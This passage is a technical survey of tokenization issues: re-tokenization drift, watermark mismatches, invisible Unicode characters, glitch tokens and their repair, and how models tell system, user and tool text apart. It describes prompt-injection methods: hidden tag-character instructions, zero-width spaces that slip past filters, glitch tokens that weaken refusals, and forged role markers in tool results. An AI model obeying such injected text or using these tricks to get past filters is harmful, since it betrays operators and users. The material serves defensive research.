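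Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured the effect on a single training step. They computed the update from one batch of answers twice, once with the original tokens and once with some tokens split in two. They then compared the distance between those updates with the distance between updates from different batches:

R = (mean distance after splitting tokens) / (mean distance after changing the batch)

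An R of 1 means splitting tokens changes the update as much as using different data does. For a small Qwen model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 gave an R of 0.556, and splitting about a third of them gave 0.945. The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they could add up over a long training run.

Real drift is much rarer than this. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded answers from four models, up to 5.2% of the answers changed, but never more than 0.08% of the tokens. Even their mildest experiment split 3% of the tokens. They also ran 18 pairs of training runs on school maths problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens in one run of each pair. The run with the original tokens finished with higher accuracy in 14 pairs, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero. Having a faithful record is therefore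 a stronger reason to keep ids than a gain in accuracy, which remains unproven.

### Measured rates of mismatch

Drift also affects watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of tokens that help others recognise its text. A detector receives only the text, so it has to encode the text again. In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) generated 1,000 texts of each length with each of three models and counted how many had different tokens after being encoded again.

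| Tokens generated | Llama-2-7b, English | Swallow-7b, Japanese | Qwen2.5-7b, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

In 400-token texts, only 0.19% to 0.47% of tokens were inconsistent, but small rates add up over a long text. If each token in Llama's texts had an independent 0.223% chance of a mismatch, about 59% of the texts would contain at least one. The measured figure was slightly lower, at 53%, probably because one misplaced boundary affects several tokens at once.

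All of these rates, at both 100 and 400 tokens, are above 5.2%, the highest that Dong and Qin found. Yan and Murawaki used free continuations by base models, whereas Dong and Qin used answers to maths problems, which are more predictable. To know the rate for a particular system, an operator has to measure it on that system's output.

Some mismatches disappear as the text grows. A Japanese or Chinese character can take several tokens, and it cannot be decoded correctly until the last one arrives. In Swallow and Qwen, more than 80% of the tokens that caused a mismatch when they first appeared no longer caused one by the end of the text, compared with about 9% in Llama 2. A server that tests each token as it arrives would therefore reject many valid tokens. Yan and Murawaki's watermarking method waits for a set number of further tokens and goes back to choose a different token only if the mismatch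 remains.

### Characters that people cannot see

Two texts can also look identical on screen but contain different characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters in the world's scripts, allows é to be written as either a single character or an e followed by a combining accent. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, the first form takes two bytes and the second takes three. A tokenizer that works directly on those bytes gives the two forms different ids.

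Unicode normalisation converts such variants to a common form. The form called NFC combines letters with their accents where it can. NFKC goes further and replaces variants such as the full-width letters used in East Asian typesetting with ordinary ones. Some tokenizers normalise text before encoding it, and others do not. With a tokenizer that does, both versions of é produce the same ids, and decoding returns the normalised version. If E is the encoder and D the decoder, some texts x then have

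D(E(x)) ≠ x

which is the condition that LangSec researchers use to define a failure of communication. It is harmless when only an accent changes form, but it can matter if another program checked the original characters.

Other characters are invisible. A zero-width space marks a place where a line may break, and Unicode's tag characters include copies of the basic Latin letters that most screens do not display. Tokenizers still encode these characters. In the rail example, the company's staff could see an ordinary notice about engineering works on the station's page while the model received the notice and a hidden instruction. Invisible characters can also hide a word from a filter. An exact search would miss a banned word with a zero-width space in the middle, but a model that copes with misspellings may still recognize the word.

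Normalisation does not solve this problem, because both NFC and NFKC leave zero-width spaces and tag characters in place and neither merges look-alike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic a. Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text. Standard Persian spelling uses a zero-width character, many emoji use another to join their parts, and the flag emoji of England and Scotland contain tag characters. A more careful operator removes or flags invisible characters only where they have no such use.

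If an operator filters a message before normalising it with NFKC, full-width letters that the filter ignored can also turn into the word it was meant to block. Normalising the text once, before both the filter and the chat template, gives them the same characters. A filter whose tokenizer differs from the model's may still split that text into different tokens.

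## Glitch tokens and their repair

A model can fail on noncanonical sequences because they were rare in its training data. It can fail on a canonical sequence for the same reason if the sequence contains a token that was rare in training. In early 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* by Cooper and Watkins described a set of such tokens, which became known as glitch tokens, in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. (Other researchers usually cite the work as Rumbelow and Watkins, because Jessica Cooper then published as Rumbelow.)

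Some of the tokens made the models insult the user, and the versions tuned to follow instructions behaved most strangely. Many also made GPT-3 give varying answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, where the model should always pick its most likely next token. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) recounts that the tokens stood out because their vectors lay closest to the average of all the vectors in the vocabulary.

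*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) records further examples from text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model. When asked to repeat SolidGoldMagikarp, the model answered "Distribute". It could answer a question about the game studio Nitrome when the tokenizer split the name into two tokens, Nit + rome. Without the space before the name, the tokenizer produced the single token TheNitrome, and the model wrote about curry dishes.

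The tokenizer worked correctly in these cases, and decoding its output would have returned exactly what the user typed. The model nevertheless interpreted the tokens as different text, even though no boundary between messages had moved.

### Vocabulary entries with little training

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and from a smaller collection of text. Byte-pair encoding adds a string to the vocabulary if it is common in that collection. If the string is rare in or missing from the model's training data, the token's embedding vector stays close to its starting value.

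A single document can be enough to create a vocabulary entry. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched the published tokenizer data of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, and traced several long tokens to one file that demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be. It traced others to a list of Wordle solutions in Swiss German dialects. Other under-trained entries are left over from merging. GPT-2's tokenizer built TheNitrome as a step towards TheNitromeFan, apparently a username. The shorter entry stayed in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer produces it only when the rest of the name is missing.

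Models that share a tokenizer provide good evidence for this explanation. GPT-NeoX-20B and its tokenizer were trained on the same data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens among the model's 993 most suspicious entries. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it had more than 170. GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200 and 103, compared with 49 and 67 in two sizes of GPT-2. SolidGoldMagikarp was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, so a list of glitch tokens from one model may not apply to another with the same vocabulary.

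### Detecting under-trained tokens

Earlier researchers had found glitch tokens by analysing particular models and tokenizers, but they lacked a reliable automatic method that worked across many models. Land and Bartolo developed one that starts by applying the round-trip test to each entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. If the same id doesn't come back, the entry is unreachable, which means no text produces it. The usual cause is a configuration error. Cohere's Command R models, for example, contained more than 1,400 manually added emoji that their tokenizer never used.

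Some vocabulary entries hold only part of a character's bytes and have no text of their own, so the round trip of decoding an entry to text and encoding it again cannot test them. Land and Bartolo set aside these entries and those that fail the round trip, because they could not write test prompts for either group automatically.

Land and Bartolo list reserved tokens separately. Developers keep many of them as spares for later fine-tuning, and the model Jamba had 1,542 untrained ones. But some reserved tokens that should have been untrained had clearly appeared in training. Land and Bartolo suspect that code and guides about language models contained the tokens' text, which the tokenizer converted into reserved ids, as it does with forged role markers.

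StarCoder2's tokenizer had a related fault. It lacked an entry for one byte value and replaced that byte with the reserved token that marks the end of a text. Someone could therefore insert this token without typing any of the characters that spell it.

The second stage uses the model's weights to look for signs of missing training. There are two indicators:

- **Length of the input vector.** Training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token appears in the input. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The vector of an unused token therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value.
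- **Direction of the output vector.** A model also has an output vector for each token, which it uses to score that token as a possible next one. Every training step lowers the scores of wrong tokens, so tokens that are never correct drift in a common direction.

To measure the second indicator, Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of tokens known to be unused. If u is this average and e is the output vector of the token under test, the cosine distance is

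C = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

The cosine distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so a small distance is suspicious. Some models use the same vectors for input and output. Every training step changes these shared vectors, so Land and Bartolo use only the cosine distance for such models.

The last stage tests whether the model can repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens. The prompts are so repetitive that a normal token becomes a very likely continuation. A token counts as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

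OLMo's developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in training, and the indicators closely followed those counts. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, of which 175 were already on the 2% shortlist.

The repetition test can also misclassify tokens. A model reads the marker that starts a text but never has to write it, so even a well-trained marker can fail the test. Tokens that pass can still cause trouble in other prompts, because the 1% threshold is strict.

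Across the models tested, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo had no access to the weights of commercial models, so they could only prompt those models to repeat tokens that were likely to be under-trained. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many of these tokens. Claude 2.1 also failed on some, but Claude 3, which seems to use a different tokenizer, failed on none.

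Li and colleagues noticed that the vectors of glitch tokens form clusters, so they built a detector that searches near known ones. *GlitchProber* (2024) detects glitch tokens by their effect on the model's intermediate layers, which it learns from a small labelled sample. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, used only the output vectors of gpt-oss-120b to find a glitch token already well known among Chinese, Japanese and Korean users.

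### Under-trained tokens and failed tests

Li and colleagues defined glitch tokens by behaviour. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. A token that failed any of the three tasks counted as a glitch token, and they collected 7,895 of them. They sorted the tokens into five types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Joined words | ByPrimaryKey |
| Letters that form no word | davidjl |
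| Only punctuation or symbols | Brackets and quotation marks |
| Letters mixed with symbols | \GeneratedValue |
| Text with non-ASCII characters | réalis |

They also grouped the wrong answers into spelling mistakes, refusals, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question and random characters. When a model failed to repeat a token, it most often produced random characters, which made up 72% of GPT-4's failures on that task.

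This definition also covers ordinary words that a model gets wrong. GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy", and Llama 2 turned the common German word "wurden" into "werden". Glitch tokens, so defined, made up 2% to 3% of the tokens in three datasets of instructions and chats, which is surprisingly high if most of them were rare in training.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten models on the same three tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, 22,026 entries, or 17.17% of the vocabulary, failed at least one task. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.43% of a vocabulary of the same size.

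The breakdown for Llama-3.1-8B shows where part of the difference comes from:

| Result | Entries | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to repeat the token | 11,733 | 9.15% |
| Repeats it but misspells it | 4,846 | 3.78% |
| Fails only at counting characters | 5,447 | 4.25% |
| Passes all three | 106,230 | 82.83% |

A model receives a token's id, not its spelling, so it can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues reply that more than 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, which suggests that failures depend on the token. But letters are also harder to count in some well-trained words than in others.

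Even the repetition figure is about 21 times Land and Bartolo's count. Land and Bartolo tested only 2,540 candidates and required a probability below 1%. Tang and colleagues tested every entry, including the partial characters that Land and Bartolo had set aside, and counted any reply that did not match the token byte for byte. The 17.17% therefore measures how often the model mishandles single tokens, and is weak evidence of how many were missing from its training.

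### Repairing tokens without changing the model

A glitch token can cause wrong answers in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fortawesome", the name behind an icon library, and it described a game about building forts. When they put a space between "fort" and "awesome", it described the icon library.

Earlier repairs changed the model's internals. GlitchProber corrects the activity of selected neurons as the model runs. GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's vector with those of normal neighbours, and GlitchCleaner trains a small added component that switches on for the affected tokens. After any of these changes, a company may have to retest the whole model. Tang and colleagues wanted a repair that leaves the weights unchanged. They relied on the finding by Zheng and colleagues that models usually process text correctly even when it is split into tokens in an unusual way.

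The simplest approach is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the text in smaller pieces. On Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Deleting the rule splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on it.

Tang and colleagues deleted the rules for all known glitch tokens at once and tested the vocabulary again:

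| Model | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Glitch rate before | Glitch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.82% | 9.73% | 17.17% | 18.91% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.73% | 6.48% | 11.86% | 12.74% |

The glitch rate rose because there are many more normal tokens to break than glitch tokens to fix. On Llama-3.1-8B, the deletion fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. Deleting more rules to split the tokens more finely did even more damage.

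GlitchPatch leaves the merge rules in place. The tokenizer runs as usual, and a small program then looks up each id in a table and replaces known glitch tokens with normal tokens that spell the same text. If E is the tokenizer's encoder, D its decoder and R the replacement step, every input x must satisfy

D(R(E(x))) = D(E(x))

so both sequences decode to the same bytes. "Infrastructure" keeps its single token because R acts only after all merges are complete.

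To build the table, the program turns each glitch token into a graph whose nodes are the boundaries of its bytes. An edge connects two boundaries when any normal token in the vocabulary matches the bytes between them, and each path from the first boundary to the last is a possible replacement. When Tang and colleagues allowed only pieces from the tokenizer's own merge history, the share of tokens fixed on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50% to 73.82%.

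A quick score, based on how often the individual tokens and neighbouring pairs fail, selects up to eight routes. Each must then pass one repetition, one spelling and one counting test. Routes that pass receive a score from 12 further tests:

U = F/12 − 2G/P − 0.02A/8

F is the number of failed tests the replacement fixes, P is the number the original token passed, G is the number of those the replacement breaks, and A is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the original passes four tests, and a replacement fixes six others, breaks one and adds two tokens. The score is 6/12 − 2/4 − 0.005 = −0.005. The program rejects it because a replacement must score more than 0.05. If the replacement broke none, it would score 0.495. The best route must also pass four final tests before it enters the table.

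GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across the ten models, with a range of 80.50% to 91.04%. The average glitch rate fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. GlitchCleaner fixed 70.73%, GlitchEdit 58.39% and GlitchProber 24.63%. The tests behind these figures were worded differently from those used to select the replacements, but covered the same three skills.

The program never changes a normal token's id, so no normal token could get worse, but some answers did. On four general benchmarks, 489 questions contained a token that GlitchPatch replaced. Five answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

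The practical benefit is clearer on tasks that depend on the affected strings. Tang and colleagues asked five models to answer questions about names, copy sentences and complete code, all containing glitch tokens. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. About a third of the answers were still wrong, partly because GlitchPatch had no usable replacement for some tokens. On Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens had no replacement at all.

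An operator has to rebuild the table after any change to the weights or tokenizer. Rebuilding it took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors. The repaired sequences are also noncanonical, so a server that decodes and re-encodes the prompt would restore the glitch token.

### Reports from GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues say that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one report for each model. Only the GPT-5 report is clearly about a vocabulary entry.

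The evidence for glitch tokens in GPT-5 comes from a 2025 study by Finke. OpenAI keeps GPT-5's weights private but published those of gpt-oss. The gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card. Finke reports that GPT-5 uses the same family of tokenizer, so tokens with unusual vectors in gpt-oss may be worth trying on GPT-5. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

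Many of the other suspicious tokens were Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke asked the models to translate 50 of these phrases and identify their language, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 got some right every time and others never. Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the phrases were readable and GPT-5's errors came from how it handled them.

These tokens had unusually long vectors, so a search for short ones would have missed them. The short vectors in gpt-oss belonged almost entirely to reserved tokens and unused bytes. Finke concludes that GPT-5 had seen at least some of the phrases in training, since it could translate them. A commenter on the study warned that many factors affect a vector's length and that length alone cannot settle the question.

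The GPT-6 citation is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, and its title describes an endless loop of repeated tokens. A loop is weak evidence of a glitch token, because models also get stuck on common words, whose tokens are not under-trained. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes how Claude Opus 4.6 repeated "are" about a thousand times. A reply calls this a known issue that also affected DeepSeek and Codex models.

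*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a different kind of failure in Claude Opus 5, one that involved no unusual vocabulary entry. A short message of ordinary words that broke off early could make the model write the rest of the user's message instead of a reply. When asked about the added text, the model attributed it to the user. Other people had mixed success in reproducing this, and one commenter called it a problem with how the model perceives roles.

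*Claude Opus 5 dangling document effect* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) tests whether the strange text had leaked from the chat template. The model received the unfinished start of a file and continued from the last characters, even extending the final word. The blogger concluded that the template was not at fault. The test shows that the model was continuing the user's text, but it doesn't rule out a template that failed to open the assistant's turn, which could produce the same behaviour.

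Tang and colleagues' own tests provide better evidence about recent models. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 vocabulary entries.

### Misreading and unsafe behaviour

The evidence that glitch tokens cause misreading is strong. Several teams found the effect independently in many models, and anyone with the weights can repeat the tests. The effect also extends beyond artificial tasks. When Tang and colleagues put sampled glitch tokens in names, sentences and code, the models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens.

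Misreading can cause a control failure even if the model otherwise follows instructions. Suppose the rail company forbids bookings with a ticket seller whose name is a glitch token. If the model misreads the name, it may not identify the seller and could buy the ticket. A filter that compares text would still match the name, since the characters are unchanged.

Less evidence shows that glitch tokens make models produce harmful content. Cooper and Watkins reported insults from GPT-3. Li and colleagues concluded that glitch tokens can trigger toxic output, but illustrated this with a single insult from text-davinci-003. Another of their examples is evidence against this conclusion, because GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word and they counted the refusal as a symptom. Land and Bartolo mentioned that under-trained tokens might help people bypass safety training, but did not test this.

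Tang and colleagues provide the most direct test. They inserted a glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests for three models, and another model judged the replies:

| Model | Unsafe replies before repair | After GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |

The repair changed only the token ids, so the lower rates suggest that the ids affected whether the models refused. The average rate fell from 23.4% to 6.1%. This drop of about 17 points is too large to attribute to errors by the judge, which agreed with human annotators in 93% of a sample.

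The experiment did not test the same requests without glitch tokens, so some of the 23.4% may be requests that the models would have answered anyway. The comparison also does not show whether every glitch token has this effect or only some do. A fuller test would insert normal tokens into the same requests and split some of those tokens as GlitchPatch does. This would separate the effect of a glitch token from that of odd text or a different segmentation.

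## How models tell who is speaking

The model is the last parser to read a prompt, and the only one whose rules nobody has written down. Researchers infer these rules by giving the model the same words in different roles and comparing its answers, or by examining its activations as it processes the words.

### A score for separating instructions from data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Let s be a task, d the data for it, and x a short extra request. The separation score is

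sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

where + joins two texts, D measures how much two distributions of answers differ, and E averages over many examples. A model that carries out x wherever it appears gives similar answers in both cases and scores close to zero.

Nobody can calculate D over every possible answer, so the researchers look for a telltale word instead. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the extra request is to name a group of crows. If the answer contains "murder", the model has carried out the request. To calculate the practical score, the researchers take the cases where the word appears when x is among the instructions, and find the share of these in which it does not appear when x is in the data. If the word appears in 80 cases when x is an instruction, and still appears in 60 of those when x is data, the score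 is 20/80, or 25%.

Nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 examples. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, but reached 95.3% when the prompt specified which block to obey. That may overstate GPT-4's ability, because it had helped to write the examples. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of requests they carried out when those requests were properly part of their instructions fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

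A high score doesn't always mean that a model separates instructions from data well. Gemma-2B had the highest score without any special prompt, yet it carried out only 36.7% of the extra requests even when they were given as instructions. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once. A low score can also understate how well a model separates the two, because the test put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to obey users.

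### Shortcuts that models learn

A model can resist known attacks by recognising their wording, without learning who is speaking. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rank system messages above user messages, then told it to ignore its constraints. It refused 99.8% of the requests that followed when this instruction was in the user's message, and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to the speaker.

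The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples to study roles without attack wording. In each example, the user's message could be read as either data or a request. For instance, the system message might ask the model to label a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user might write "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical". They then tested the model on attacks that were absent from its training.

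Wang and colleagues found that a model had learned to tell system messages from user messages by the type of task. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's output stayed largely the same. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model resisted 96% of one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, up from 33%.

The retrained model relied on a different shortcut and obeyed whatever came first. On one attack, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the key instruction. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after it. To separate the effect of distance from that of meaning, the researchers inserted empty tokens in one test and, in another, changed only the position ids, the numbers that mark each token's place. Both changes weakened the key instruction's effect. If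 the rail company opened its system message with a page of background, a model like this might give less weight to the rule against unconfirmed bookings.

Wang and colleagues used position ids for the repair too. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. They gave it position

k + 1 + d

and kept the usual order within each message. The best gap d was 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model resisted after training on the original examples.

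| Attack | Llama, normal positions | Llama, with gap | Gemma, normal positions | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, asks for a summary | 90 | 85 | 99 | 99 |
| Gandalf, says to ignore instructions | 86 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| TensorTrust, extracts the system prompt | 33 | 62 | 70 | 92 |
| TensorTrust, hijacks the task | 33 | 37 | 37 | 50 |

The gap helped in most cases and barely affected Llama's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Training the role markers' own vectors raised Llama's resistance to extraction only from 33% to 35%. The swapped examples worked better than the gap against this attack, but Wang and colleagues expect that patching shortcuts one at a time would expose others.

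### Role probes

When a model obeys a web page, its output doesn't show whether it mistook the page for the user or identified the page correctly and obeyed it anyway. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) looks inside models to distinguish the two cases.

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. For a token with numbers h, the probe gives each role r a probability

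P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ exp(w_j · h + b_j)

where w_r and b_r are weights that the probe learns for role r, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role a token's "CoTness", after chain of thought, and the probability of the user role its "Userness". This section calls them the reasoning score and the user score.

In ordinary conversations, text inside user markers tends to sound like a user, so a probe trained on it might learn the style rather than the effect of the markers. Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping each of 250 passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were the same in every role, the probe could learn only how the markers changed the model's activations. They trained a separate probe at each layer and left out the marker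 tokens themselves.

They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the average reasoning score of the text that the model had originally written as reasoning.

| Markers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| No markers | 83% |
| Whole conversation inside user markers | 85% |

With correct markers, the user's text scored 3% as reasoning and the assistant's replies 5%, so the probes worked on real conversation despite being trained without any. But the reasoning-style text kept its reasoning score when the markers were removed, and inside user markers its user score was 2%. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion: the model represents text as coming from the role it resembles rather than its actual role.

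They repeated the test with user messages from 200 real conversations, this time placing the messages inside tool markers, as happens when a tool returns a web page with text that reads like a customer's message.

| Model | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
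| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Even a missing space can matter. In gpt-oss-20b, reasoning begins straight after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and gets a different token from "The" in mid-sentence. Only the version without the space strongly raised the reasoning score. Tokens further into the prompt also scored lower as system text, and inserting more system markers made no difference. This fits the second shortcut that Wang and colleagues found.

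### Role confusion and attack success

Ye and colleagues also showed that text imitating a model's own reasoning can make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Their test of ordinary prompt injection is more relevant to agents like the rail assistant. They put the same command in web pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates attributed the command to the user, and others gave a different source or none.

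Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the role declared in the template.

The researchers claim that this correlation is causal. In a forum discussion, charlescye, one of the study's authors, argues that success can't have caused the score because the score comes before the model's answer. The author also argues that any hidden third factor would have to vary with the role markers, respond to a false claim about the speaker and affect compliance, which would make it much the same as the perceived role. The argument is reasonable but assumes that a template affects success only through the perceived role. A template might also increase compliance by making the command look like a live request instead of a quoted example.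 The same author reports that early attempts to change the model's behaviour by shifting its activations along the probe's direction weren't robust, and regards that direction as a measurement of the role, not its cause.

Later studies support the link between role confusion and successful injection but don't settle it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted role probes to measure how strongly injected text registered as a system message, and compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless prompts. They report the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen3.6 this was 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. On Gemma 4 the figures were closer, at 0.802 and 0.757. A measure of how far the model's attention moves away from the trusted instruction did better on successful attacks,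 at 0.949 on Qwen3.6 and 0.887 on Gemma 4. Role confusion is therefore probably only part of what makes an injection work.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tried to change behaviour directly by editing Qwen-2.5-7B's activations along the direction that separates a command to carry out from the same command quoted as data. In layers 18 to 22, the edit switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. In layers 8 to 16 it never did, although probes could read the role at layers before the edits began to work. Being able to read the role at a given layer therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it there. The test prompts also differed in which tool they requested, so the edit may have carried more than information about roles.

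### Style and reserved tokens

The probe results seem to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that reserved tokens carry authority, although the two studies did different things. If models identify the speaker by style, changing a forged marker's token ids should make little difference, but on Llama-3.1-8B it changed the direct-harm attack's success rate by 58 points.

| | Ye and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
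|---|---|---|
| Models | gpt-oss, Nemotron-3-Nano, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS-36B, Qwen3-8B and 32B |
| What varied | Genuine markers around text of a given style | Token ids of forged markers, with the text fixed |
| Place of the marker | Around a whole conversation | Directly before the injected instruction |
| What they measured | Role scores inside the model | Calls to the attacker's tool |

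In the probe tests, a genuine marker indicated one speaker while the style of the words inside it suggested another, and the marker was sometimes hundreds of tokens away. In the forged-marker tests, the marker and the words both indicated a new speaker. Style could therefore outweigh the marker in the probe tests even though a reserved token strengthened the forged-marker attacks.

The choice of models matters too. Qwen3 is the only family in both studies, and Zhan and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B relied mostly on visible text to tell who was speaking. Ye and colleagues found similar evidence in gpt-oss-20b. Of the injection templates they tested, the one with the highest user score used another model's role markers, which gpt-oss reads as ordinary text.

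*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* gives more direct evidence that models rely on these cues to different degrees. The researchers asked models whether a snippet came from a tool result. In one test, they pasted several real messages into a single message, so only the content was misleading. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text and added imitation markers, so only the structure was misleading. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with the misleading content.

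Training can change how much a model relies on content and structure to tell who is speaking. The same researchers built a tiny model that at first relied on content. After they trained it to resist misleading content, it relied on structure, and imitation markers could mislead it. Qwen3.5-27B initially failed tests with misleading content and with imitation markers, and fine-tuning it against one gave it little or no protection from the other.

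Ye and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a model cannot distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that actually has that role. In their own data, tool markers raised the tool score of user-style text on Qwen3-30B-A3B from 4.1% to 19.5%. *Nameless Tokenization* also found that, on some models, a warning to treat the user's message as data stopped a plain-text injection but stopped a forged turn only after the researchers removed the reserved id. Running role probes on the prompts from Zhan and colleagues would show directly whether a reserved id changes the role that the model assigns to the words after it.

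### Is prompt injection a parsing fault?

Some security specialists reject the comparison with parsing altogether. One is David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* under that name on 8 December 2025. SQL injection is the web-form flaw to which Karpathy compared the default handling of reserved tokens. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command.

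David C argues that a language model has no inherent separation between instructions and data to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. On this view, a prompt has no single correct parse that the model could get wrong. Training and labels add the distinction to a technology that lacks it, so prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that people can trick into using privileges they don't have themselves.

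The question of who is speaking has a correct answer, because the server records which message each token came from. If the server attributes a sentence to a web page and the model attributes it to the user, that is a parser differential, whether or not the model stores data separately.

Tests on agents suggest that models can mistake a forged user message for a real one. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* measured how often models carried out malicious tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark when the user requested them, and when a forged user message in a tool result did. The rates were 28.6% and 29.7% for Claude Opus 5, and 49.8% and 47.8% for GPT-5.4. Both models declined many of the tasks, but about equally often in the two cases, as one would expect if they had mistaken the forged message for the user's. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.8, at 34.8% and 22.0%. The test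 let the attacker insert any characters, which some real tools would prevent.

The architecture allows a model to identify the speaker correctly. If only the template can produce reserved tokens, the model can look back to the latest one and read the role name after it. Two layers are enough to apply this rule, but ordinary training doesn't reliably teach it. The lack of a separate channel for data is also a design choice, since *ASIDE* (2025) gives data and instructions different input vectors.

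Because the server knows the true role of each passage, an operator can also do a form of differential testing by comparing that role with the one the model assigns. Asking the model directly was unreliable, because an injection could contain instructions on what to answer. Linear probes, which the researchers trained on conversations made of random tokens, worked much better. They separated clean prompts from forged messages almost perfectly, including the forged messages that direct questioning had missed.

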